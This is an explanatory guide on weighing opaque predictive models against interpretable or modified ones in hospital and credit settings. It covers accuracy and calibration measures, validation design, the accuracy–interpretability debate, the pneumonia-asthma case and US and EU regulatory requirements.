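# Choosing between an opaque predictive model and one modified to explain itself, and validating the modified model

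## What it means to modify a model so that it explains itself

Organisations use predictive models to estimate outcomes for individual people, such as whether a patient will deteriorate or a borrower will repay. Many of these models are opaque, or "black boxes", meaning that nobody can follow how they get from input to prediction, not even the engineers who trained them. A developer who wants reasons along with the predictions can try to explain the opaque model from outside or replace it with a modified model that has a built-in explanation mechanism. The replacement may predict differently from the original, and possibly worse.

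A hospital may want to predict which patients on a ward will need intensive care within a day. Its best model combines several hundred decision trees, and no doctor can check how it arrived at a risk of 60% for one patient. Another model adds up points for a few factors, such as age and falling blood pressure. If a doctor knows that the blood pressure reading came from a faulty cuff, they can see how much to discount the result. However, this model ranks patients slightly less well. A lender choosing between two credit-scoring models faces much the same trade-off, though the person who wants the reasons may be a rejected applicant.

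Whether the hospital should switch depends on how large "slightly" is, and on whether the listed points really produce the prediction.

### Three ways to get reasons

The hospital could leave its opaque model unchanged and compute explanations afterwards. Christoph Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter, calls this post-hoc interpretability because the developer applies the method after training. LIME, one widely used method, generates many altered copies of a single patient's record and runs the opaque model on all of them. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original record, and the linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. SHAP, another post-hoc method, splits one prediction into contributions from each input feature, measured from a baseline.

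Neither method changes the model, so a patient with a predicted risk of 31% keeps that prediction, and every measure of accuracy stays the same. But *Improving Explanations* (2026) notes that some post-hoc methods work through a proxy model, and their explanations may be less faithful to the process they describe. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further, arguing that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself.

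The hospital could instead train an interpretable model from the start. The training algorithm then searches only among models that people can read, such as short decision trees, logistic regressions, or additive models, which fit one curve per feature and add up the curves' values. Some of these models are easier to read than others. Nobody can hold a regression with hundreds of features in mind, as Molnar's chapter points out, but a reader can still inspect any one of its coefficients. Rudin describes a spectrum, from models in which a person can see how all the variables act together to models with one light constraint, such as requiring that predicted risk never fall as a certain measurement rises.

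With images or text, a readable model of the raw input is rarely useful, since a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Developers therefore often keep most of a neural network and rebuild part of it around an explanation mechanism. *Methods Overview* gives the example of ProtoViT, an image classifier that calculates its output as a weighted sum over prototypes, which are selected training images and parts of them. Another design, the concept bottleneck, passes the prediction through a layer of named features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) justifies modifying language models on the grounds that standard training optimises prediction and does not tie the output to variables that could serve as an explanation. A post-hoc method may find such variables in the finished model, but standard training does not guarantee that they exist.

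These categories overlap. Boosted trees are an opaque method, but if the developer limits each tree to a single split, the same software produces something close to an additive model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US defence research agency DARPA, listed three strategies that roughly match the hospital's options: "model induction" (probing a black box to infer an approximate, explainable model), "interpretable models" and "deep explanation" (modified neural networks). The boundaries are similarly unclear there, because DARPA also listed under deep explanation the training of a second network to write explanations for the first, which can leave the first network's predictions unchanged.

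A practical way to sort such cases is to run the original and the new version on the same inputs. If the design allows any prediction to differ, the new version's accuracy may differ too. Whether the new version replaces the original also depends on how it is used. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) describes turning post-hoc explanations into small predictors to score how much of the original model each explanation captures, and does not propose deploying them. A hospital that treated patients based on one of these predictors would have replaced its model, whatever it called the change.

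Interpretable models and rebuilt networks may be less accurate than opaque models because both restrict what training can find. Let F be a large family of models and G the readable models inside it. The lowest training error in G can't be lower than the lowest in F, because every member of G is also in F. This guarantee covers only the training data and only the best member of each family, which training algorithms often miss. On new patients, the model from the smaller family may do as well or better, because it had less room to fit chance patterns in the training sample. The accuracy gap is the difference in predictive performance between the original opaque model (the reference model) and the modified model on the same cases, and it has to be measured.

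### AUC, calibration and held-out data

A risk model can rank patients correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities, so the hospital needs at least two measures.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well a model orders patients by risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain it as the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a patient who had the event than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

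Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In the example from *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% go on to have the event.

The following invented figures cover ten patients, four of whom needed intensive care. The last column simply halves the opaque model's probabilities.

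| Patient | Needed intensive care | Opaque model | Modified model | Opaque model, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 4 | no | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | yes | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 6 | no | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 7 | no | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 8 | no | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 9 | no | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
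| 10 | no | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Sum | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Four patients with the event and six without make 24 pairs. The opaque model orders all of them correctly except patients 5 and 4, so its AUC is 23/24, or 0.96. The modified model makes the same error and also ranks patient 3 below patient 4 and patient 5 below patient 6. That leaves 21 correct pairs, an AUC of 0.88 and an accuracy gap of 0.08. Both models predict four events in total, and four occurred. Matching totals are the weakest form of calibration, since a model can overstate low risks, understate high ones and still get the total right, but ten patients are too few for a finer check.

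Halving the probabilities doesn't change the patients' order, so the AUC is still 0.96, but the predicted total falls to two events. If the ward moves everyone with a risk of 0.5 or more to intensive care, it moves four patients using the original opaque model, three of them correctly, and nobody using the halved version. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in a study of 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery. A developer who compares two models on AUC alone could damage calibration during the modification without noticing.

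Sample size also matters. Even with those 894 women, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.89 to 0.93, which is wider than the difference of 0.01 or 0.02 that often separates a readable model from an opaque one.

These numbers mean little if the developer trained the models on the same ten patients. Held-out test data are cases the developer excludes from training and uses only to measure performance. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) drew samples of different sizes from a trial with 20,207 trauma patients and fitted models to predict death in hospital within 28 days, using four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. A model fitted to all the data had an AUC of 0.815. Models fitted to small samples and tested on those same samples had AUCs from 0.7 to just under 1, and the average was far too high. This overestimation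 grows with the complexity of the model, so a comparison on training data will tend to favor the opaque model.

Collins and colleagues advise against splitting the data once at random in most cases, because the split leaves too few patients for both training and testing. They prefer methods that reuse all the data, such as cross-validation, in which the developer divides the cases into groups, tests on each group after training on the others, and averages the results. Testing on data from another hospital or a later year can show whether the model still works when the patients change.

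### Where the idea of a trade-off came from

The best-known account of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), which divided statisticians into two cultures. Most assumed that a particular random process produced the data and estimated its parameters. A small minority, including Breiman, treated the process as unknown and judged any algorithm by its accuracy on new cases. Of the minority's tools, Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, in which many randomised trees vote on each case, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

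Breiman supported the grades with test errors on ten data sets. On letter recognition, a single tree misclassified 12.4% of cases and a forest 3.4%. On breast cancer, the figures were 5.9% and 2.9%. Breiman concluded that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, and advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards, which is the post-hoc approach. The diabetes result fits this general rule poorly, since the forest cut the error only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

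Fifteen years later DARPA built a research programme on the same premise. Its call for proposals described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. The programme's chart, which plots families of models by accuracy and explainability, became a common picture of the trade-off, but it contains no measurements. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call it notional, as do DARPA's industry-day slides.

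Rudin objected that the chart has no data and no units on either axis, and that comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with deep learning from 2018 would be unfair. She argues that accuracy and interpretability do not necessarily conflict, and that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data are structured and the features meaningful. Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, but reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions significantly. This is a participant's account of a single project with very noisy data. It does show how reading a model can lead to better data and better predictions, which Breiman's table could not show because a table of test errors holds the data fixed.

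*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) replies that Breiman's simple models were too weak a comparison. They were linear models and trees from CART, which chooses splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Modern software can search for accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, and where many models fit the data about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, and grants that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language. Breiman's results fit this claim fairly well. The forest gained a great deal on letters, where the right answer is seldom in doubt, and almost nothing on diabetes. Breast cancer is harder to place, since the forest halved an error that was already small.

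The two positions differ less than the slogans suggest, and neither lets the hospital predict the gap between its own models. *Improving Explanations* still describes the trade-off as contentious and reports that sceptics point to the lack of any objective measure of interpretability. Without such a measure, nobody can draw DARPA's curve from data. The hospital can still measure the gap between two particular models on particular patients.

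### The order of the work

The hospital first has to decide who will use the model's reasons and for what. A doctor looking for a faulty reading needs different reasons than a regulator does, and the law may rule out some options before any testing starts. The hospital then needs well-built candidates of both kinds, because the accuracy gap will look too large if the readable model is built carelessly and may not show up if the opaque one is neglected. A good additive model may be enough for patient records in tables, but for medical scans the explanation mechanism usually has to be built into a neural network.

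Next, the hospital tests whether the modified model's loss of accuracy stays within a limit set in advance, and looks for losses that an average hides, for example among patients of one age group. If the model passes, the hospital still has to check that its predictions depend on the reasons it displays. The unchanged opaque model is still a candidate, so its post-hoc explanations need their own tests. Finally, doctors should work with each version before the hospital chooses, since people can misread a faithful explanation or follow a wrong prediction because the explanation that came with it was plausible.

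## Deciding what the explanation is for and what regulators require

Four groups might want reasons for the predictions of the hospital's ward model: the developers who maintain it, the doctors who act on it, the patients whose care it affects, and the officials who check it. Which tests matter depends on what each group wants the reasons for.

### Four purposes and the evidence each calls for

Developers use explanations to find faults. They need a view of the whole model, including how it treats types of patient who seldom appear in the data. Explaining single predictions is a slow way to find faults, since a developer would have to come across a patient whom the fault affects. One test is to plant a fault, for example by altering the outcomes of every patient with a certain condition in the training data, and then compare how many developers find it with and without the explanation. An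 explanation that passes this test could still be far too technical for a doctor.

A doctor on the ward has little time to decide whether to overrule the model for one patient. An explanation helps if it lets the doctor compare what the model used with what the doctor knows, as with the faulty blood pressure cuff. Evidence that it helps has to come from doctors' decisions, not from a survey in which they rate it as helpful. With the explanation, they should overrule more of the wrong predictions without overruling more of the right ones.

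A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether the lender used wrong information, or what to change before applying again. One explanation may not answer both questions. For example, "length of residence" could be the true reason for a refusal, but the applicant could do nothing about it except wait. To test such a reason, the lender can change that factor, rerun the model and see whether the decision changes. It should also ask applicants what they understood from the explanation.

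Regulators mostly need evidence about the model as a whole: how well it performs on new cases and for different groups of people, its known limits, and records that let others repeat the tests. They may not need explanations of individual predictions. Explanations become more important to them when outcome data are missing. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so no accuracy test covers them directly, and an examiner may have to look at how the model treats them instead.

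### A fault that held-out data could not show

In the mid-1990s, a US research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. They had an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on another. The researchers nevertheless decided not to try them on patients.

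The warning came from a less accurate model made of readable if-then rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account from inside the project, the team took the rule to doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals regarded asthma as a serious complication and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients.

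The trouble lies in which risk the model estimates. Write Y for death, x for a patient's features and a for the care the patient receives. A model trained on hospital records estimates

P(Y | x) = Σₐ P(Y | x, a) · P(a | x),

which is the risk of death averaged over the care that hospitals usually give such patients. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs P(Y | x, a = home), the risk without hospital care.

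Suppose that asthmatic patients have a 5% risk of death in intensive care and a 25% risk at home, and that hospitals put 95% of them in intensive care. Their recorded death rate will be 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%. A model that predicts 6% for asthmatic patients is perfectly calibrated for them as a group. But if a hospital uses it to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, it will send home its asthmatic patients, even though their risk of death at home is 25%.

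Testing on held-out patients can't reveal this fault because they received the same kind of care. The asthmatic patients in the test set mostly survived too, so the model scores well for predicting that they would. Correcting the fault would, if anything, lower the measured AUC. Testing on data from a second hospital wouldn't reveal the fault either if its doctors were equally careful with asthma.

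Caruana and colleagues infer that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, since they were trained on the same records. The project team could have corrected the asthma error, for example by removing that feature and retraining, but rejected the networks because nobody knew what else needed correcting. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had the same asthma error, but as a single negative weight that a developer could set to zero or make positive.

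Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They fitted an additive model with heat maps for ten pairs of features, and the asthma pattern appeared again. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that the original project had not noticed and that may have the same cause. The heart rate curve led them to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and nobody had a rate between 40 and 120. Apparently whoever prepared the data had entered every normal rate as zero.

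Each curve averages zero over the training set, so a developer can delete the asthma curve or redraw it by hand without changing the others. Retraining without the asthma feature is less predictable, because a related feature such as wheezing could take over part of its effect.

The case shows convincingly that a model can do well on held-out data and still be dangerous, but it is a weaker argument for replacing opaque models. Reading the rules helped only because doctors knew that asthma is a serious risk. The additive model also has small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86, and the explanations offered for them, such as the effects of retirement, were only guesses. A developer might also have found the asthma pattern without changing the neural network, by running it on the same patients with asthma switched on and off. But somebody would have had to think of asthma first, or use a post-hoc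 method that searched every feature and had good fidelity, meaning that it closely reproduced the network's behaviour.

Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model suits health insurers, who want to predict what happens under usual care. The model does need repair before a doctor uses it to choose treatment.

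### Guidance for US banks

A regulator can require an interpretable model, an explanation from whatever model the organisation uses, or only evidence that the model performs well. None of the main US and EU rules for credit and medical devices requires an interpretable model, but their other requirements differ considerably.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on managing model risk that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't binding, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The Office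 of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including those two kinds.

For a bank choosing between two credit models, the most relevant part concerns conceptual soundness, meaning whether a model's design and assumptions make sense. The regulators accept that theory is not always a practical way to judge this, and name "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as alternatives. Comparing an opaque model with a modified one is a form of benchmarking, so a bank could keep using the opaque model, build a readable one only to check it, and investigate the cases where the two disagree.

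The guidance also treats complexity as a source of risk, so an opaque model that decides on a large loan portfolio should get closer scrutiny than a simple scorecard for a small one. The bank largely decides how much closer. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators dropped the old guidance's specific benchmarking procedures and put less weight on validators being organisationally separate from developers. SR 26-2 calls for evidence that a model is sound and performs as expected, and an explanation is one way to supply some of it.

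### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, binds lenders whatever kind of model they use. Its notification rule, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, generally gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant the decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

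The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks strange, so if the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the notice has to include it. The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted, and the bureau thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

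Even with a fully readable scorecard, the main reason can depend on the comparison the lender makes. The interpretation accepts at least two comparisons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. In an invented example, an applicant got 40 points for payment history and 20 for card balances. Applicants who only just passed averaged 55 and 40, so card balances are the larger shortfall, by 20 points to 15. All applicants together averaged 70 and 45, which makes payment history the larger shortfall, by 30 points to 25. Both rankings are lawful and accurately describe the same model.

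An additive model already has points like these. With an opaque model, the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution, perhaps with SHAP, and needs grounds for believing that the estimates are accurate. Regulation B thus requires an explanation but not a particular type of model. The required explanation gives little help to an applicant who wants to contest the decision. Applicants who learn that their card balances counted against them can check whether the lender had the right balances, but can't tell how much lower the balances would have to be for approval.

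In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders may not use complex algorithms if that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from its sample form when the real reason was something else. The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. Lenders must still give accurate reasons because the regulation and its official interpretation remain, but they no longer have official guidance on how that duty applies to opaque models.

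There may be a replacement. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a trade-press column by a vendor's chief executive, reports that the bureau restated its position in a new circular on May 5, 2026. The CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page lists rules from April and May 2026 but no such circular, so a lender should find the circular before relying on it. One of the listed rules removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results, even without intent. The bureau's summary of that rule mentions no change to refusal notices.

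### The EU's AI Act and data protection law

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and software that scores people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limits and, where applicable, include information that helps explain the output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse it.

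These two articles mainly serve the doctor or loan officer who has to decide when to overrule a model. They require usable information and real control, which a provider could offer with an opaque model and good interpretation tools. Article 14 refers to such tools. A provider that offered only a test AUC would probably not meet the requirements.

If a decision seriously affects someone and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 lets them ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right doesn't require an interpretable model, and it can apply even if a human made the final decision using the system's output. It covers only uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, with an exception for critical infrastructure, and only where other EU law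 doesn't already provide the same right. So a patient can't use it for decisions involving a medical device that counts as high-risk only because of product-safety law.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed many of these duties. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Both articles will apply from December 2, 2027 to Annex III uses and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products under EU safety law.

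Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it still appears to apply from the original date of August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines them is among the postponed provisions, so it is doubtful that anyone can enforce Article 86 before December 2027. A cautious lender would still prepare its explanations now.

Timing also affects the decision to switch models. Article 111 largely exempts high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. Replacing an opaque model with a modified one could count as such a change, so a lender that waited until 2028 to do this might bring its system under the Act.

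The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted that phrase in a February 2025 case. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might meet that standard, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

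This ruling requires an explanation that people can understand, which a readable model doesn't necessarily provide. A lender could publish every coefficient of an additive model and still not comply, while a lender with an opaque model might comply by rerunning it with a higher income or a lower debt and reporting how the result changed. The right to an explanation applies only to decisions made solely by automated means. But a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, as the Court held in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The right probably wouldn't cover a hospital ward model whose predictions doctors seriously review.

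### Changing the model inside a US medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, so a company that wants to replace the opaque model in a device it already sells may need the agency's clearance first. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The company needs a new clearance before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Switching to a model that gives some patients different predictions will often be such a change, even if the average accuracy stays the same.

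Since December 2022, US law has also allowed a company to describe future changes to a device in its application, in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain a description of each modification, a protocol for carrying it out and an assessment of its impact. The protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests and releasing updates. The company sets acceptance criteria in advance and does not release a version that fails them. For the impact assessment, the company compares the device with and without each modification, much as a developer would compare a reference model with its modified version.

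Such plans suit companies that expect to retrain the same model on new data. A plan would cover a switch to a model with a built-in explanation mechanism only if the company had foreseen the switch, described it specifically enough for the FDA to judge, and kept the device's intended use the same. Otherwise, the company has to apply the ordinary test for whether a change needs a new clearance. Because the explanations change what the doctor sees, they may also call for tests with users.

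The FDA's rules on changes require evidence that the new version is safe and effective, but not an interpretable model or an explanation of each prediction. Explanations can also affect whether the software counts as a device in the first place. US law exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, but a model that works from patient records might, and readable reasons would make it easier for doctors to review the basis for its recommendations.

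## Measuring the accuracy gap on tabular data

The ward model uses patient records, which form a table with one row per patient and one column per measurement. Several kinds of readable model compete with opaque ones on data like these, so the size of the accuracy gap depends a good deal on which readable model the hospital picks and how much work it puts into the readable and opaque models.

### What additive models and small trees can represent

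For most tables, a modern additive model is the readable candidate to try first. If p is the probability that a patient will need intensive care, the model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ₍ⱼ,ₖ₎ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

Here β₀ is a constant, xⱼ is the patient's value for feature j, and fⱼ is a curve that turns this value into points. The second sum covers a few chosen pairs of features, and a reader can view each pair's contribution as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

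The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a later version of the method that Caruana and colleagues used on the pneumonia data. It learns a curve for each feature by boosting. The algorithm takes one feature, fits a very small tree to the remaining error, adds a fraction of that tree to the model, and moves on to the next feature. After thousands of rounds, the trees for age add up to a single step-shaped curve. Unlike a straight line, this curve can bend, jump or level off. Rudin gives the example of criminal reoffending, where risk should fall with age and then flatten out.

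An additive model has trouble with effects that depend on three or more features together. Suppose that three conditions add nothing to a patient's score separately or in pairs but add 4 points together, and that all eight combinations are equally common. The best least-squares fit without pairwise terms gives patients with all three conditions only 2 points and wrongly gives 1 point to patients with two. Adding pairwise terms raises the score for patients with all three to 3.5 points, but the fit is still off by half a point for everyone. If the effect needs four conditions, the best fit with pairwise terms gives patients with all four only 2.75 of the 4 points. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as losing performance on data dominated by high-order interactions but staying competitive with neural networks on tables in general, particularly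 small ones.

A decision tree has the opposite strengths. It can use three splits to isolate patients who have all three conditions, but it handles a smooth trend badly. A tree with eight leaves can give at most eight different risk estimates, so many patients get the same one.

If two features matter only in combination, neither may look useful as a first split, so CART, which chooses one split at a time, can miss them. Generalised optimal sparse decision trees (GOSDT) avoid this by searching for the tree that minimises training error plus a penalty for each leaf. The search needs yes-or-no features, so a person or another algorithm must first turn a feature such as age into questions such as "over 65?".

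Rudin blamed Breiman's trade-off partly on CART's weakness. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that better optimisation closes the gap. On 79 classification data sets, GOSDT trees had far fewer nodes than ordinary trees but took roughly a hundred times as long to train and predicted slightly less well. On this evidence, optimisation improves a tree's readability more reliably than its accuracy.

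### Building candidates that deserve to be compared

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, gradually moving to more complex ones, with additive models in between, and measuring performance at each step. For the hospital, the simplest model could be logistic regression or the paper score that nurses already use. If the opaque model is barely more accurate than that, the hospital would lose little accuracy by giving it up.

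People often exaggerate the accuracy gap by comparing the opaque model with only the simplest readable one. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a credit-scoring data set on which logistic regression had an AUC of 0.841, an EBM 0.865, and the best boosted trees 0.867. The EBM was only 0.002 behind the boosted trees, but a lender who tried only logistic regression and boosted trees would have measured a gap of 0.026.

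Equal tuning effort matters as much. Most learning algorithms have settings, called hyperparameters, that the developer chooses before training, such as the size of each tree or the number of pairs in an additive model. IGANN's creators often found that their method, which builds an additive model's curves with neural networks, was more accurate than EBM. Billa and colleagues later found EBM more accurate, and they attribute the disagreement to the earlier tests having set EBM's number of pairs to zero.

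A comparison can also understate the accuracy gap if the opaque model is left untuned. Erickson and colleagues rate models with Elo, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means about ten expected wins for each loss. At default settings, EBM and LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, had almost identical ratings of 1202 and 1206. The researchers then tried 200 random settings for each and averaged the predictions of the better versions. LightGBM rose to 1532 and EBM only to 1292. A developer who tuned only the EBM would have found that it rated higher than LightGBM.

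However, averaging several versions of a readable model can make it harder to read. Averaging the scores of several additive models gives another additive model, though perhaps with more feature pairs to read. If the developer averages their probabilities instead, the log-odds no longer divide exactly into one curve per feature. The hospital should therefore test the single EBM whose curves the doctors will see. EBM scored 1236 on the leaderboard when it was tuned without averaging across settings.

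Tuning can also inflate a model's measured accuracy if the hospital reports the score that the best setting got during tuning. Suppose that 200 settings are equally good and that chance shifts each measured AUC independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest measured AUC will be about 0.027 too high. In practice the bias is smaller, because the settings are scored on the same patients and their errors are correlated. It can still easily exceed the gap the hospital is trying to measure, and it favours the model that had more settings to try.

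Nested cross-validation keeps the data used to choose a model's settings separate from the data used to measure its accuracy. The hospital divides its patients into, say, three outer groups and sets one aside. It splits the patients in the other two into eight inner groups, compares settings on them by ordinary cross-validation, and picks the best. It then scores the model with those settings on the group it set aside. It repeats this with each outer group in turn, using the same groups for every candidate model.

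Erickson and colleagues used this design and repeated the three-way outer split three times on most data sets and ten times on small ones. With 201 settings, eight inner groups and nine outer tests, one kind of model requires about 14,500 fits on one data set. A hospital can manage with fewer settings. But when Erickson and colleagues replaced inner cross-validation with a single validation sample, every model looked worse than it should have, and the rankings shifted towards models that average many versions internally.

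The splits have to suit the model's intended use as well as be identical for both models. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people who use the same payment records. One looks for fraud among past transactions, so a random split is suitable. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens, and so has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. With a random split, the second person would overrate any model that exploits information from the future.

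The hospital should test the ward model on data from later months than the training data. It should also keep all of a patient's stays on the same side of the split, or a flexible model may score well by recognising patients. If a group of hospitals wants to use the model at a new site, it should test the model on hospitals left out of the training data entirely.

### When many models fit equally well

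A theoretical reason to expect a small gap on many tables is that many different models often predict about equally well, which Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 linear regressions that use exactly five of them, and often many of these come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

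For Breiman, this was a warning to statisticians who treated their one fitted model as a picture of nature. Rudin uses the same fact as an argument for simple models. Let F be a large, flexible family of models, L(f) the error of model f, and f* the best model in the family. The Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as good as the best:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

Suppose every model in F has a simple model within distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' predictions differ. Suppose also that the Rashomon set contains some model f and every model within δ of it. Then the simple model within δ of f is also in the Rashomon set, so its error is within ε of the best. The larger the Rashomon set, the less closely the simple models need to approximate the complex ones for this argument to hold.

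Rudin argues that the set is often large because outcomes are noisy. Noise makes measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on new cases. The developer then has to use a less flexible family of models, in which a larger share perform about equally well.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, described a case of this in a comment printed with Breiman's paper. Fair Isaac's scorecards were additive models that divided each borrower characteristic into ranges and assigned points to each range. Hoadley had 36 characteristics available and found that every model using between 27 and 36 of them performed the same on the test sample. He kept the one with 27 and tried to improve it with adjustments for particular groups of borrowers, which would have captured interactions, but none helped. A colleague had earlier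 built a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, and the scorecard slightly outperformed it.

Breiman replied that the Fair Isaac algorithm was an exception, but Rudin argues that it is the norm. This case can't settle the disagreement. Hoadley wrote that he could not claim the approach would work for every data set, and his comment doesn't establish that the neural network was developed as carefully as the scorecard.

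His model was also less simple than it sounds. It had 27 characteristics and 162 separate weights, while a typical scorecard had about 15 characteristics, so he called it the "Fat Scorecard". It beat the more traditional, thinner scorecard on the original test sample and on samples taken one, two and three years later. These results support additive models against neural networks, but they count against the idea that a very short model is enough.

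Rudin's argument holds only under certain conditions. If the outcome follows almost exactly from the inputs, few models may come close to the best one, and all of those may be complex. If the outcome depends on combinations of many features, additive models may not be accurate enough to fall inside the Rashomon set. Even if a good simple model exists, the training algorithm may not find it. Hospital outcomes are noisy, which favours the argument, but checking the other conditions for the ward model requires fitting the candidates.

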